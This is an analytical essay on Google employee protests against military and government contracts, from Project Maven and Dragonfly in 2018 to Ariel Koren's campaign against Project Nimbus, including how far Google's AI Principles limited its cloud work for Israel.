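# Ariel Koren and the Google Employee Protests Against Military AI

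## The Google protests of 2018: Project Maven, Dragonfly and the Walkout

Ariel Koren was a marketing manager at Google who campaigned from 2021 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli state, including its military. She resigned in August 2022. Her campaign can be compared with the protests of 2018, when Google staff objected to a military AI contract and the company decided not to renew it.

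### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video each day than its analysts could watch. To help them, software would identify vehicles and other objects, in as many as 38 categories, and let the military follow individuals as they came and went. Conger and Cameron broke the news of Google's involvement in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A company spokesperson told them that Google supplied programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

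That last phrase was hard to defend, because software that only labels objects can still help people choose targets. The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017, and according to The Intercept (2018), the image analysis was meant to improve the targeting of bombing strikes.

Google won the Project Maven contract in September 2017 and, according to The Intercept, tried to conceal it behind a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Bloomberg reported in *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) that most staff outside the cloud division did not know about the contract until February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. The press reported on it in March.

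Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Their letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full, opens with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel the project at once, and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those purposes. Besides the moral argument, much of the letter is about Google's brand and its ability to hire.

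Counts of the signers differ, mostly because the number grew. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 in April, Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in May, and Bloomberg over 4,000 in June, or roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts* (Hendrix, 2026) gives a figure of more than 5,000, from an interview with a Google engineer identified only as Alex. Alex had been at Google for seven years by then, and so joined in about 2019, after the protest, which makes the 2018 counts better evidence.

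About a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that might end in someone's death. Others complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen, or cited unrelated grievances such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. A complication was that if Google was really supplying only open-source software, the military could go on using it without Google's help.

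Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Agencies that handle sensitive data often want this separation, and without it Google would struggle to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and told them the feature would be postponed. Another said only that the group had got the feature's scope reduced. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that their refusal had been a catalyst for the larger protests. Bloomberg also noted that the feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could have found other engineers to do it.

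In May, Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company. On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. The signers had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google would keep working on Maven until the 18-month term ended in March 2019. The Intercept reported that Google had made no commitment to stay out of other military AI contracts.

Google mainly gave up the business that might have followed. Greene had told staff that the deal was worth $9 million. Later reports put the expected revenue at $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million, and she admitted in an internal email, "I did not always have accurate information". She wrote that she had not corrected the figure sooner because she feared the correction would leak.

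### The AI Principles

The protesters' second demand, for a policy, had a longer afterlife. In April 2018 Greene told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, as Fortune reported from an account in Defense One. Google published the AI Principles on 7 June. The text that Google put out has seven objectives, among them social benefit, safety and accountability to people, and then a list under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". The list has four entries:

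- **Harmful technologies.** Google ruled out those that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The next sentence loosens this considerably. Where there is a material risk of harm, Google may still proceed if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. This is a weighing of costs and benefits, and Google does the weighing.
- **Weapons.** The entry covers weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". A guidance system for a missile plainly falls under it. Software that sorts drone footage is a harder case, since one can describe its principal purpose as sorting footage.
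- **Surveillance.** Google would not build technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Surveillance as such remained permissible, and the text does not specify the norms.
- **Breaches of law and rights.** The last entry excludes technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The test is again the purpose of the technology. A general tool that a customer turns to an unlawful end does not clearly fail it.

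On 4 February 2025, Google removed its limits on weapons and certain surveillance technologies, according to a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025).

Immediately after the list, Google said that it was not developing AI for weapons but would "continue our work with governments and the military" in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would actively look for more such work. Elsewhere in the text, Google promised to consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions, a distinction that matters a good deal to a company that sells cloud services.

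The 2018 principles were narrower than what the protesters had asked for and what some employees now remember. Alex told Hendrix that under the old rules Google's AI "cannot be used for military purposes, period", but the 2018 text contains no such rule. It also names no body to enforce its rules, although enforcement had been part of the original demand.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI contract, saying it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI principles. GZERO Media noted that Google would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier, so the company was not refusing all military work.

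### Dragonfly

Two months after Google published the principles, its staff learned from the press about Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would leave out results the Chinese government censors. Google had withdrawn its earlier censored search service from China in 2010. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that managers held one of the first group meetings about Dragonfly in February 2017 and that executives threatened to fire employees who spoke out.

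About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter in August 2018. In the full text, which Gizmodo published in *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest*, the signers wrote that Google had decided on Dragonfly in secret and had continued it "even with the AI Principles in place", which "makes clear that the Principles alone are not enough". Later summaries, including Hendrix's, say the signers argued that Dragonfly violated the AI Principles. That claim appears in an email that two employees circulated with the letter, which BuzzFeed News quotes in *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*.

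The difference matters because the letter was mostly about procedure. Its signers wanted an ethics review structure with rank-and-file representatives, ombudspeople whom employees would help choose, and enough openness for each person to decide ethically what to work on. They also wanted published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap. In the covering email, the two organisers said that simply fighting the latest project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and assumed that employees knew about the project in the first place. People were arguing about Dragonfly on the same internal lists where they had argued about Maven.

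In November, Google employees (2018) made a blunter demand. In a public letter signed with their real names, they joined Amnesty International in calling on Google to cancel Dragonfly. They said they objected to "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable", not to China as such.

The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) traces the end of Dragonfly to a dispute over data. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory, and Dragonfly's engineers had used the searches people typed there to work out which results the censors would block. Google's privacy staff, who should have reviewed this, learned of it from The Intercept's reporting and confronted the executives in charge. After a series of discussions, Google told the engineers to stop using the data. They had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries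 such as the United States and Malaysia instead, but these were too different to tune the product with. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other work.

Two sources also told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside the company appeared to have forced executives to shelve the plan. I would not give the petition sole credit, because the privacy team had formal authority over the data and the petitioners did not. The team learned of the problem, though, only because someone had talked to a journalist.

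In December 2018 Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch the search engine "right now". In July 2019 Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript Hawley's office published as *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). When BuzzFeed News asked whether that ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson said only that Google had no plans for one and was not working on one (*A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated”…*).

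### The Google Walkout

The largest Google protest of 2018 was about the company's handling of sexual harassment, not AI. On 1 November more than 20,000 employees and contractors (the organisers' figure) walked out in 50 cities. The New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Android, $90 million on his departure after it learned of a sexual misconduct allegation against him. Segarra (2018), in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*, put the turnout at about 20 per cent of Google's employees, which is probably somewhat high because the crowd included contractors.

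The organisers wanted Google to stop forcing employees to take harassment and discrimination complaints to private arbitration instead of court. They also asked for equal pay and opportunity, a public report on sexual harassment, a clear process for reporting misconduct, an employee representative on the board, and a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive.

Pichai told staff before the Walkout that the company supported them, and he responded a week after it with a memo, reproduced in Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies*. He made arbitration optional for individual sexual harassment and assault claims, promised more detailed reporting on investigations, and let employees bring a companion to human resources interviews. The memo contains nothing about a board seat for employees, and it did not guarantee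 the new protections to temporary staff and contractors, who made up nearly half the workforce. In December, organisers complained in Business Insider's *Organizers of the successful Google employee walkout* (2018) that the arbitration change left out discrimination cases. Google later dropped forced arbitration for its employees more broadly, which BNN Bloomberg credited to the Walkout.

The Walkout mattered to the protests over military contracts because it showed that Google's workers could stop work together. It drew several times as many people as the Maven petition and won concessions within a week. It also made retaliation an issue in itself.

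In April 2019 two of the Walkout's organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, published an internal letter about how Google had treated them since the protest. Kowitt (2019) obtained the letter and reported on it in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Whittaker wrote that, after Google disbanded an AI ethics council to which employees had objected, she was told she could stay at the company only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, an outside research body she had co-founded. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that two months after the Walkout she was told she would be demoted and lose half the people who reported to her. When she complained, her manager began to ignore her and the company told her to take medical leave, though she was not ill. Management investigated and reversed the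 demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

These are the women's own accounts, and Google denied them. A spokesperson said "There has been no retaliation here" and described reassignments as a normal part of business. Whittaker and Stapleton led a town hall on the subject that roughly 10,000 employees watched, according to an internal posting that Fortune (2019) cited. Stapleton resigned in May and Whittaker in July, according to Interface's *Labor struggles in (big) tech*, a set of slides from a Princeton discussion group.

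### Border agencies, firings and a union

Employees protested over government contracts again in August 2019, when a group calling itself Googlers for Human Rights petitioned the company not to bid for a cloud contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Google Employees Call For Pledge Not to Work With ICE* (2019). They wanted Google to withhold infrastructure, funding and engineering from CBP and two other agencies that deal with immigrants until those agencies stopped "engaging in human rights abuses". Hundreds signed at first, and more than a thousand eventually did, according to Hendrix, who also writes that the campaign led to no cancelled contract.

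On 25 November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in such protests: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. A company memo said they were fired for "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies", Vice reported. The four said they had raised concerns about Google's work with CBP, among other things. A fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, lost her job soon afterwards. She had written a browser pop-up that told colleagues about their right to organise.

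The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that investigates complaints of retaliation against workers who organise, took up part of the case. In December 2020 it issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on workers and of firing Berland and Spiers to discourage activism, and it sought their reinstatement, according to Fortune (2020). Such a complaint is an accusation that a judge must then decide. KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* quotes a statement in which Google maintained that the employees had committed "a serious violation of our policies". Berland settled privately in 2021 on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2021) reported that the NLRB was then still pursuing the allegation that Google had fired employees for protesting against its relationship with CBP.

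In 2020 more than a thousand employees asked Google to stop selling to police departments with records of racial discrimination, and in December over 2,600 people signed a letter of protest when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru was forced out. The Alphabet Workers Union followed in January 2021, giving the organisers something more permanent than petitions. Hendrix presents the union as the product of these years of protest. It is open to employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to temporary workers, vendors and contractors, whom Pichai's memo after the Walkout had not clearly covered. Koren was a member.

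## Koren's campaign against Project Nimbus and what it took from 2018

In April 2021, three months after Google workers founded their union, the Israeli Finance Ministry announced that Google and Amazon would build Project Nimbus. The ministry described it as an "all-encompassing cloud solution" for "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to Computer Weekly's *Google workers oppose cloud contract with Israeli government*. The two companies build data centres in Israel to provide it. The $1.2 billion contract took effect that July and runs for seven years.

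Koren joined Google in 2015 and marketed its classroom software in Latin America, a job unrelated to Project Nimbus. She began organising inside the company a year before the contract, during an argument about a donation.

### The donation dispute

After the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, Google announced a $1 million gift to the Movement for Black Lives. Members of the Jewglers, Google's group for Jewish employees, objected because the movement's 2016 platform had accused Israel of genocide, and they asked Google to fund a different racial-equity group. Jewish Journal's *Jewish Google Employee Quits, Claiming Retaliation for Speaking Against Google-Israel Partnership* (2022) notes that the movement's 2020 platform did not mention Israel.

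Google made the donation anyway, according to The Forward's *At Google, Jewish employees battling for influence clash over Israel*. Months later it agreed to give $100,000 each to four organisations that the Jewglers had chosen, on condition that nobody publicised the donations. The four were the Anti-Defamation League, the American Jewish Committee, the Simon Wiesenthal Center and an Israeli nonprofit called Fighting Online Antisemitism.

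Koren gave a different account in a 2022 podcast interview with The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian news site. She said that Google had emailed its Jewish employees an apology for the original donation, and that she and others had petitioned the company to take the apology back. She called the four recipients right-wing groups that were "aligned with the Trump administration" and had formal relationships with the Israeli military. The Forward supports only a little of this. It reported that the head of the Wiesenthal Center had backed Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, and that progressive groups had accused the Anti-Defamation League of using antisemitism charges to defend Israeli policy, but neither point shows a formal relationship with the Israeli military.

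Koren and Gabriel Schubiner, a Google software engineer, set up a rival group that became known as Jewish Diaspora in Tech. Koren argued that executives treat an official employee group as the voice of its whole community, so Jews who disagreed with the Jewglers needed their own group. It had about 500 members by 2022, but Google did not recognise it and anyone could join, so the figure does not show how many Jewish dissenters there were. The Jerusalem Post reported that the faction that had opposed the four grants had about 28 people.

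### Two letters and a campaign

In May 2021, during a war in which Israeli attacks killed more than 250 people in Gaza, both groups wanted Google to speak out. The Jewglers asked for a statement of solidarity. Colleagues in Tel Aviv were running to bomb shelters several times a day, and Jews had been attacked in American cities.

Koren's group wrote to Pichai with five demands, which Consortium News' *Google Employees Call on Company to Cut Ties to Israeli Military* (2021) printed in full. The signers wanted Google to heed its Palestinian employees, fund Palestinian relief, publicly acknowledge the harm done to Palestinians, and reject any definition of antisemitism that included criticism of Israel or Zionism. They also wanted the company to review its contracts and end those with institutions that "support Israeli violations of Palestinian rights", such as the Israeli military. They did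 not mention Nimbus. Koren says her group learned of the contract during the war and then focused its organising on it.

Some Jewglers called the letter antisemitic and demanded that Google investigate whoever had made it public. They felt that management was ignoring them too. They told The Forward that Google had declined even to share a link to a public Anti-Defamation League event, and four of them spoke only anonymously, fearing retaliation. Their complaints are hard to reconcile with Koren's later remark, in Gizmodo's *Google Worker Claims She Was Forced to Resign After Speaking Out*, that Google was "extremely receptive" to employees with pro-Israel views.

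The letter against Nimbus appeared in The Guardian in October 2021. Koren drafted it, according to Mondoweiss' *Google worker who protested Israel contract says she was forced to quit*; the Los Angeles Times' *A worker objected to Google's Israel military contract* (2022) credits her with leading the effort to draft it among workers at Google and Amazon. The signers argued that Nimbus would enable more surveillance of Palestinians and help Israel expand its settlements. They asked both companies to withdraw from the project and to stop contracting with "any and all militarized organizations in the US and beyond". The second demand was as broad as that of the 2018 Maven letter, whose signers wanted Google out of "the business of war".

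The signers of the October letter withheld their names, again for fear of retaliation, so Koren and Schubiner spoke for the campaign at Google and Bathool Syed spoke for it at Amazon. Schubiner co-wrote an opinion article for NBC News, and Koren gave a television interview to MSNBC. Both are Jewish, and they told the Los Angeles Times that this made it easier for them than for Palestinian colleagues to rebuff accusations of antisemitism.

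Koren helped to found No Tech for Apartheid, also in 2021. Haskins (2024), in *Google Workers Protest Cloud Contract With Israel’s Government*, describes it as a coalition of tech workers with organisers from two outside groups, the Muslim-led MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace. The campaigners appealed to shareholders as well as staff. In June 2022 Schubiner proposed at Alphabet's annual meeting that the company reassess its part in Nimbus. The board opposed the proposal, which won about 9 per cent of the vote, based on the totals in The Jerusalem Post.

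### The order to move to São Paulo

Koren went on disability leave in July 2021 for depression, anxiety and burnout, and was still on leave when she spoke to the press about Nimbus. Most accounts date her comments to October, though she said November in Democracy Now!'s *No Tech for Apartheid* (2022). She said that on her second day back, her manager told her that the team's business in Brazil was growing and that her job was moving to São Paulo. She had 17 business days to commit to the move or lose the job.

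She complained to Google's human resources department on 22 November. She had worked in Mexico City before the pandemic, and there had been tentative plans for her to return, but she said nobody had mentioned Brazil. Staff in São Paulo were working from home at the time. She alleged that within days of the meeting, the company was telling colleagues she would no longer be on the team. When she asked her manager why, the manager replied, "You mean you actually would consider moving to Sao Paulo?" She believed that Google was punishing her for opposing Nimbus and for reporting a teammate for harassment that March.

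With the union's help she also went to the NLRB. Anna Eshoo, the Democrat who represented Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Pichai on 14 December. She accepted that companies may choose their own contracts but said employees had a right to object to their employer's work without risking retaliation. Koren's colleagues started a petition for Google to withdraw the order.

Google said it had investigated thoroughly and "found there was no retaliation". It called the move purely a business decision, according to Jordan News' *Google employee who played key role in protest of contract with Israel*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Koren wrote in her resignation letter that human resources had conceded to her that the ultimatum was "improper and harmful" and had blamed it on miscommunication.

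The NLRB dismissed her case, finding in a letter quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the evidence "failed to establish the necessary causal link" and revealed no animus towards her. Ini, in *NYT conceals evidence on embittered Google employee*, quotes a more damaging passage, in which the board found that the decision to relocate the role "predated the asserted protected concerted activities". Ini works for CAMERA, a group that campaigns against what it regards as anti-Israel bias in the press, and complained that the New York Times had left this finding out. The complaint is fair, because readers need the finding to judge Koren's claim. The NLRB's docket page, *Google, Inc* (2021), lists a San Francisco charge against the company filed on 23 November 2021 and dismissed on 28 April 2022. The page names no complainant, but the dates fit Koren's case.

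The NLRB's finding is the best evidence against Koren. If Google had decided to move the job before she spoke out, her publicity in October cannot have been the reason. Some doubt remains, because neither Ini nor The Jerusalem Post gives the date of Google's decision, and Koren had been organising inside the company since 2020. She also said that Google had not allowed the board to speak with her manager. A business reason for moving the job would not by itself explain the short deadline. Still, her case ended at an earlier stage than those of Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, in which the NLRB had formally accused Google of breaking the law.

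Accounts also conflict on whether the order still stood when she left. Botros (2022) reported in *Google worker who opposed contract with Israel quits, claiming retaliation* that Koren did not have to move in the end, because the São Paulo post allowed remote work. On the same day, the Alphabet Workers Union said in *Jewish Google worker forced to resign after opposing company’s $1.2 billion contract* (2022) that Google had "refused to rescind its ultimatum" and that she had to move overseas or leave. Google may have kept the job formally in São Paulo while letting her do it from San Francisco, in which case the union overstated the choice she faced. In any case, Google's investigation had delayed the move, and Koren went on a second disability leave in February 2022 and never returned to work.

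### Resignation and the protests of September 2022

Koren announced her resignation on 30 August 2022 in an open letter on Medium. She said she was leaving because of "retaliation, a hostile environment, and illegal actions by the company". She wrote that Google was "aggressively pursuing military contracts" instead of listening to employees who wanted it to live up to its ethical principles. Much of the letter is about how Google treats its staff. She accused it of using its diversity programmes to silence Palestinian, Jewish, Arab and Muslim employees who objected to its business with Israel, and of treating the Jewglers as the only authority on what Jewish staff thought.

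Fifteen colleagues released testimonies the same day, thirteen of them anonymously. One wrote that the job felt like living "off the oppression of my family back home". The New York Times separately interviewed an employee whom co-workers had repeatedly reported for antisemitism. His company profile had included the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", and he had argued on internal forums that Israel was an apartheid state. He took the slogan down when asked but said he still received a formal warning and a lower performance rating, which cost him a bonus of more than $10,000.

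Google repeated that it prohibits retaliation. Business Insider's *Jewish Google worker writes letter saying she's quitting* (2022) reported that a spokesperson said the company was proud of the contract, which was for "everyday workloads such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education" and was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads". Armies also do unclassified work, so this statement did not rule out military use.

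On 8 September protesters gathered outside Google and Amazon offices in New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Durham, North Carolina. The Chief, a labour newspaper, called it the first joint in-person action by workers at the two companies against the contract. Organisers' estimates, reported by Eassa for Middle East Eye, total about 690 people, and the crowds included outside activists. Field (2022) wrote that hundreds of tech workers took part, while J. Weekly (2022) reported "dozens of employees" in San Francisco. Koren, who had left Google by then, told Middle East Eye that the companies were "refusing to listen to the thousands of voices of opposition".

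Two months later she said that the protests had led Google to finally admit on the record that the Israeli military would benefit from Nimbus, and Amazon to make its first public statement. "Worker organizing works," she concluded. These gains were small, since the Israeli Finance Ministry had named the defence establishment as a customer in its original announcement. According to Syed, Amazon's statement contained little about the contract beyond a commitment to offer its technology to customers worldwide, and the company had told The Forward much the same a year earlier.

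Koren stayed with No Tech for Apartheid after leaving Google. "We're not going anywhere until Project Nimbus does," she said in November 2022. By then, the campaign was also asking students to pledge not to work for Google or Amazon. In April 2024 its members held sit-ins at Google offices, and the company fired dozens of people, as OPB's *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’* (2024) reported.

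### Who signed what

Press reports give different signature counts for the campaign's petitions, partly because there were several. The May 2021 letter had at least 250 signers when the press first noticed it, according to The Forward's *Jewish employees urge Google to support Palestinians, reconsider contracts with Israeli entities*, and later about 600. The count for the call to leave Nimbus is less certain. Koren said in March 2022 that it had over 1,000 worker signatures, in The Forward's *A Jewish Google employee says her activism against an Israel contract*, but reports from that August and September gave lower figures.

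| Petition | Demand | Signers at the companies | Outside signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Support Palestinian staff; end contracts with the Israeli military | About 600 (The Forward) | No separate count |
| From October 2021 | Leave Nimbus | At first over 90 at Google and 300 at Amazon (Computer Weekly); by August 2022, 800 at the two together (The Jerusalem Post) or over 800 at Google alone (Gizmodo) | 37,500 |
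| Early 2022 | Withdraw the order to move Koren | Over 500 in March (Los Angeles Times); about 750 in August (Alphabet Workers Union); over 800 by November, according to Koren (The Electronic Intifada) | Over 25,000 |

Petitions do not normally lose signatures, so either Koren was counting signatures from more than one document or someone miscounted. A cautious estimate is that between 800 and a little over 1,000 workers across both companies opposed Nimbus in writing. Koren also mentioned a letter that she and 626 colleagues sent to executives about the Jewglers' bias, which may be the May 2021 letter.

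Even if all 1,000 had worked at Google, they would have been under 1 per cent of its roughly 140,000 employees, whereas about 5 per cent of full-time staff signed the Maven petition.

### How Nimbus compares with 2018

Koren saw the secrecy around Nimbus as a consequence of the Maven protest. She told Gizmodo that Google's internal communications had been relatively open until Maven and became secretive afterwards. "Nimbus is a continuation of that pattern," she said, because Google had not been "forthcoming at all with their workforce" when it launched the project.

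The events of 2018 only partly support this. Google was secretive about Maven and Dragonfly before anyone had protested against either. Nimbus was in one way the most public of the three, since the customer announced it, but Google kept secret which tools Israel would get and what Israel would do with them. Other organisers do support Koren's account of the change inside the company. Schubiner told the Los Angeles Times that Google had tightened its rules on sharing information internally and enforced them selectively to suppress dissent, and Syed said that many workers had found out about Nimbus only by chance.

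When Schubiner and Koren appeared together on Democracy Now!, Schubiner explained why Maven still encouraged the campaigners. He said that it "really set the tone for how strong tech organizing can be", and recalled that engineers close to the project had threatened to stop work. The best-documented refusal of 2018 was slightly different, because the nine engineers in Bloomberg's report refused to build the air gap, which Google needed for other government contracts.

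Koren took two positions on military work in general in the same interview with The Electronic Intifada. She first said that Google should not contract with governments and militaries "that are violating human rights", which would leave it free to work for others. Later she said that companies like Google should not be making unrestricted contracts "with any militaries, period". The October letter supports the broader reading. Most of her arguments, though, are about Israel's treatment of Palestinians and Google's inability to control which Israeli agencies use its tools.

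Koren had less leverage inside Google than the engineers had in 2018. They could delay a product by refusing to build it. Koren marketed classroom software and did no work that Nimbus needed, so she had to rely on publicity and on persuading others. Nimbus was also a harder target than Maven, which was a single project with a stated military purpose. Nimbus gives a whole government access to Google's commercial cloud platform, and the company can point to the health and education ministries among its users.

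The customer also mattered because Nimbus was a contract with Israel, a foreign state about which Google's employees disagreed bitterly. Some of the people Koren hoped to win over thought her campaign was hostile to them as Jews.

Unlike the protesters of 2018, Koren had a union. She told the Los Angeles Times that so much support would not "have been possible a few years ago before the union". But the union had been reluctant to lead campaigns against contracts, preferring to seek protections for contractors and interns. In March 2022 its executive council declined to comment on Nimbus or her case. By the day she resigned, the union was calling on Google to stop work on Nimbus.

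Koren's treatment most closely resembled that of Claire Stapleton after the Google Walkout, though Koren did not mention the Walkout on Democracy Now! or in The Electronic Intifada. Both women were marketing managers who said that Google had changed their jobs within months of a protest, and both hired lawyers and eventually resigned. Google denied retaliation in both cases. Koren thought the company had learned to avoid outright dismissals, and told Gizmodo that public scrutiny had made it "a little more creative".

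The campaigns also differed in what they needed Google to do. In 2018 the company could satisfy most of the Maven protesters by letting an 18-month contract expire, but the seven-year Nimbus contract runs until 2028.

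## Did the AI Principles restrain Google's government and military contracts?

Gizmodo reported that Koren and other workers considered Nimbus a violation of Google's AI Principles, and that she warned its tools might extend "Israel's pattern of surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. In a fuller statement a month earlier, in The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), she wrote that Google had told its staff nothing about the scope of Nimbus, and that she did not see how it could supply the Israeli government and military "while upholding the ethical commitments the company has made". She did not specify in either article which principle Google had broken.

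Schubiner made a different argument when he appeared with her on Democracy Now! in September 2022. He said Google avoided its responsibilities under the AI Principles "by claiming that cloud contracts are a neutral technology" to which the principles did not apply. An anonymous employee had made a similar point to The Intercept in July, saying that Google read its charter so narrowly that it excluded companies and governments that buy Google Cloud.

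These two complaints are partly inconsistent. If Google was right that the principles did not cover cloud customers, then Nimbus could not have violated them, and the fault lay in the principles themselves.

### Google's reply

Google's best answer is that it never promised to stay out of military work. It said in the AI Principles that it would continue this work. The day they were published, Google's cloud division listed "other forms of cloud initiatives" among the work it would keep doing for governments. A spokesperson later told Defense One that, under the principles, "our technology can be used fairly broadly by the military".

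Google describes Israel as an ordinary customer under the Nimbus contract. A spokesperson said in The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) that ministries ran their workloads on Google's commercial cloud and agreed to its terms of service. The spokesperson repeated that Nimbus was not meant for classified work or military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Pichai told Bloomberg that Nimbus was a request for proposals from Israel's Ministry of Finance, according to KQED.

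This is partly correct. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) cites internal Google reports obtained by the press. They describe Nimbus as a contract for unclassified work and a second contract, code-named Natrolite, as covering classified work. Google did not respond when asked whether it had any part in Natrolite. But the unclassified work includes that of Israel's Defence Ministry and its domestic security service, Shin Bet. Pichai was right about who ran the tender, but that does not establish who uses the cloud.

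### Did the principles cover cloud tools?

On paper, the AI Principles did restrain these contracts. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in the forbidden areas, with no exception for the cloud, and its cloud division wrote in 2018 that the ban on weaponised systems applied to "Google, including Google Cloud". Whether a technology was a general-purpose tool or a custom solution was only one of several factors to weigh, along with its likely use and the scale of its impact. A general-purpose tool might therefore get an easier review, but it still had to be reviewed.

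Google often pointed to rules other than the AI Principles. At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company kept its Nimbus work consistent with the principles. According to a transcript in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), Walker replied that everything on the public cloud "is subject to our Acceptable Use Policy and our Terms of Service". Those documents apply to customers' conduct, whereas the AI Principles covered what Google itself would build and supply.

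Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which some cloud customers test Google's tools "in line with their own AI principles". Schubiner's account of how Google treated the cloud is therefore well supported, although "neutral technology" is his own phrase for Google's position.

### A worked example: face detection

In 2022, The Intercept found training materials from an online portal for Nimbus users. They show that Nimbus offered face detection, image categorisation, object tracking and software that supposedly reads emotions. Most were standard lessons for any Google Cloud customer and gave no details of Israel's plans, but the materials mentioned courses for particular agencies and gave the Defence Ministry as an example.

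Suppose that Israel's health ministry uses face detection to count the people in its waiting rooms, on a cloud that it shares with the army. Google limited its ready-made image tool, Cloud Vision, to face detection, which finds faces in a picture but doesn't identify whose they are. The sale passes all four tests because counting patients does little harm, injures nobody, is hardly surveillance that breaks international norms, and has a lawful purpose.

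Now suppose that the army opens the same catalogue. It also contains AutoML, a service with which customers train models on their own data, so the army could in principle use its own labelled photographs to build the recognition tool that Google had left out of Cloud Vision. It could then download the model and run it on cameras or phones, where Google would see nothing. The four entries now give less comfortable answers:

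- **Overall harm.** There is a material risk, so Google would have to weigh it against the benefits and build in "appropriate safety constraints".
- **Weapons.** If the army used the model to choose whom to shoot, the finished system might well "directly facilitate injury". Google could answer that it had supplied a general training service and that the army had built the rest.
- **Surveillance.** This is the clearest problem, since identifying people under occupation without their consent is what critics of Nimbus feared. Even so, Google could dispute which norms applied, a gap that Fortune (2018) had pointed out when the principles appeared.
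- **Law and human rights.** AutoML can train a model on almost anything, so it has no unlawful purpose of its own.

Two news reports show that the Israeli army wants such tools. In 2021 The Washington Post reported on Blue Wolf, a secret military programme that monitored Palestinians with face recognition on smartphones. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the army was using the face recognition in Google Photos to identify Palestinians in Gaza for a "hit list". Google Photos is a consumer product outside Nimbus, and Google would not say whether it allowed this use.

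The same sale can be harmless or forbidden depending on how the customer uses the product. To apply its principles, Google had to either know how customers used its tools and be able to stop forbidden uses, or withhold the riskier tools from the start.

### What Google knew before it signed

In December 2020, Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, warned executives by email that if the company won the Israeli government's contract, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which the government could change unilaterally. Around the same time, lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessing the risks wrote that Google's services could be "used for, or linked to, the facilitation of human rights violations" because customers would include Israel's Defence Ministry and security agency, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald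 reprinted.

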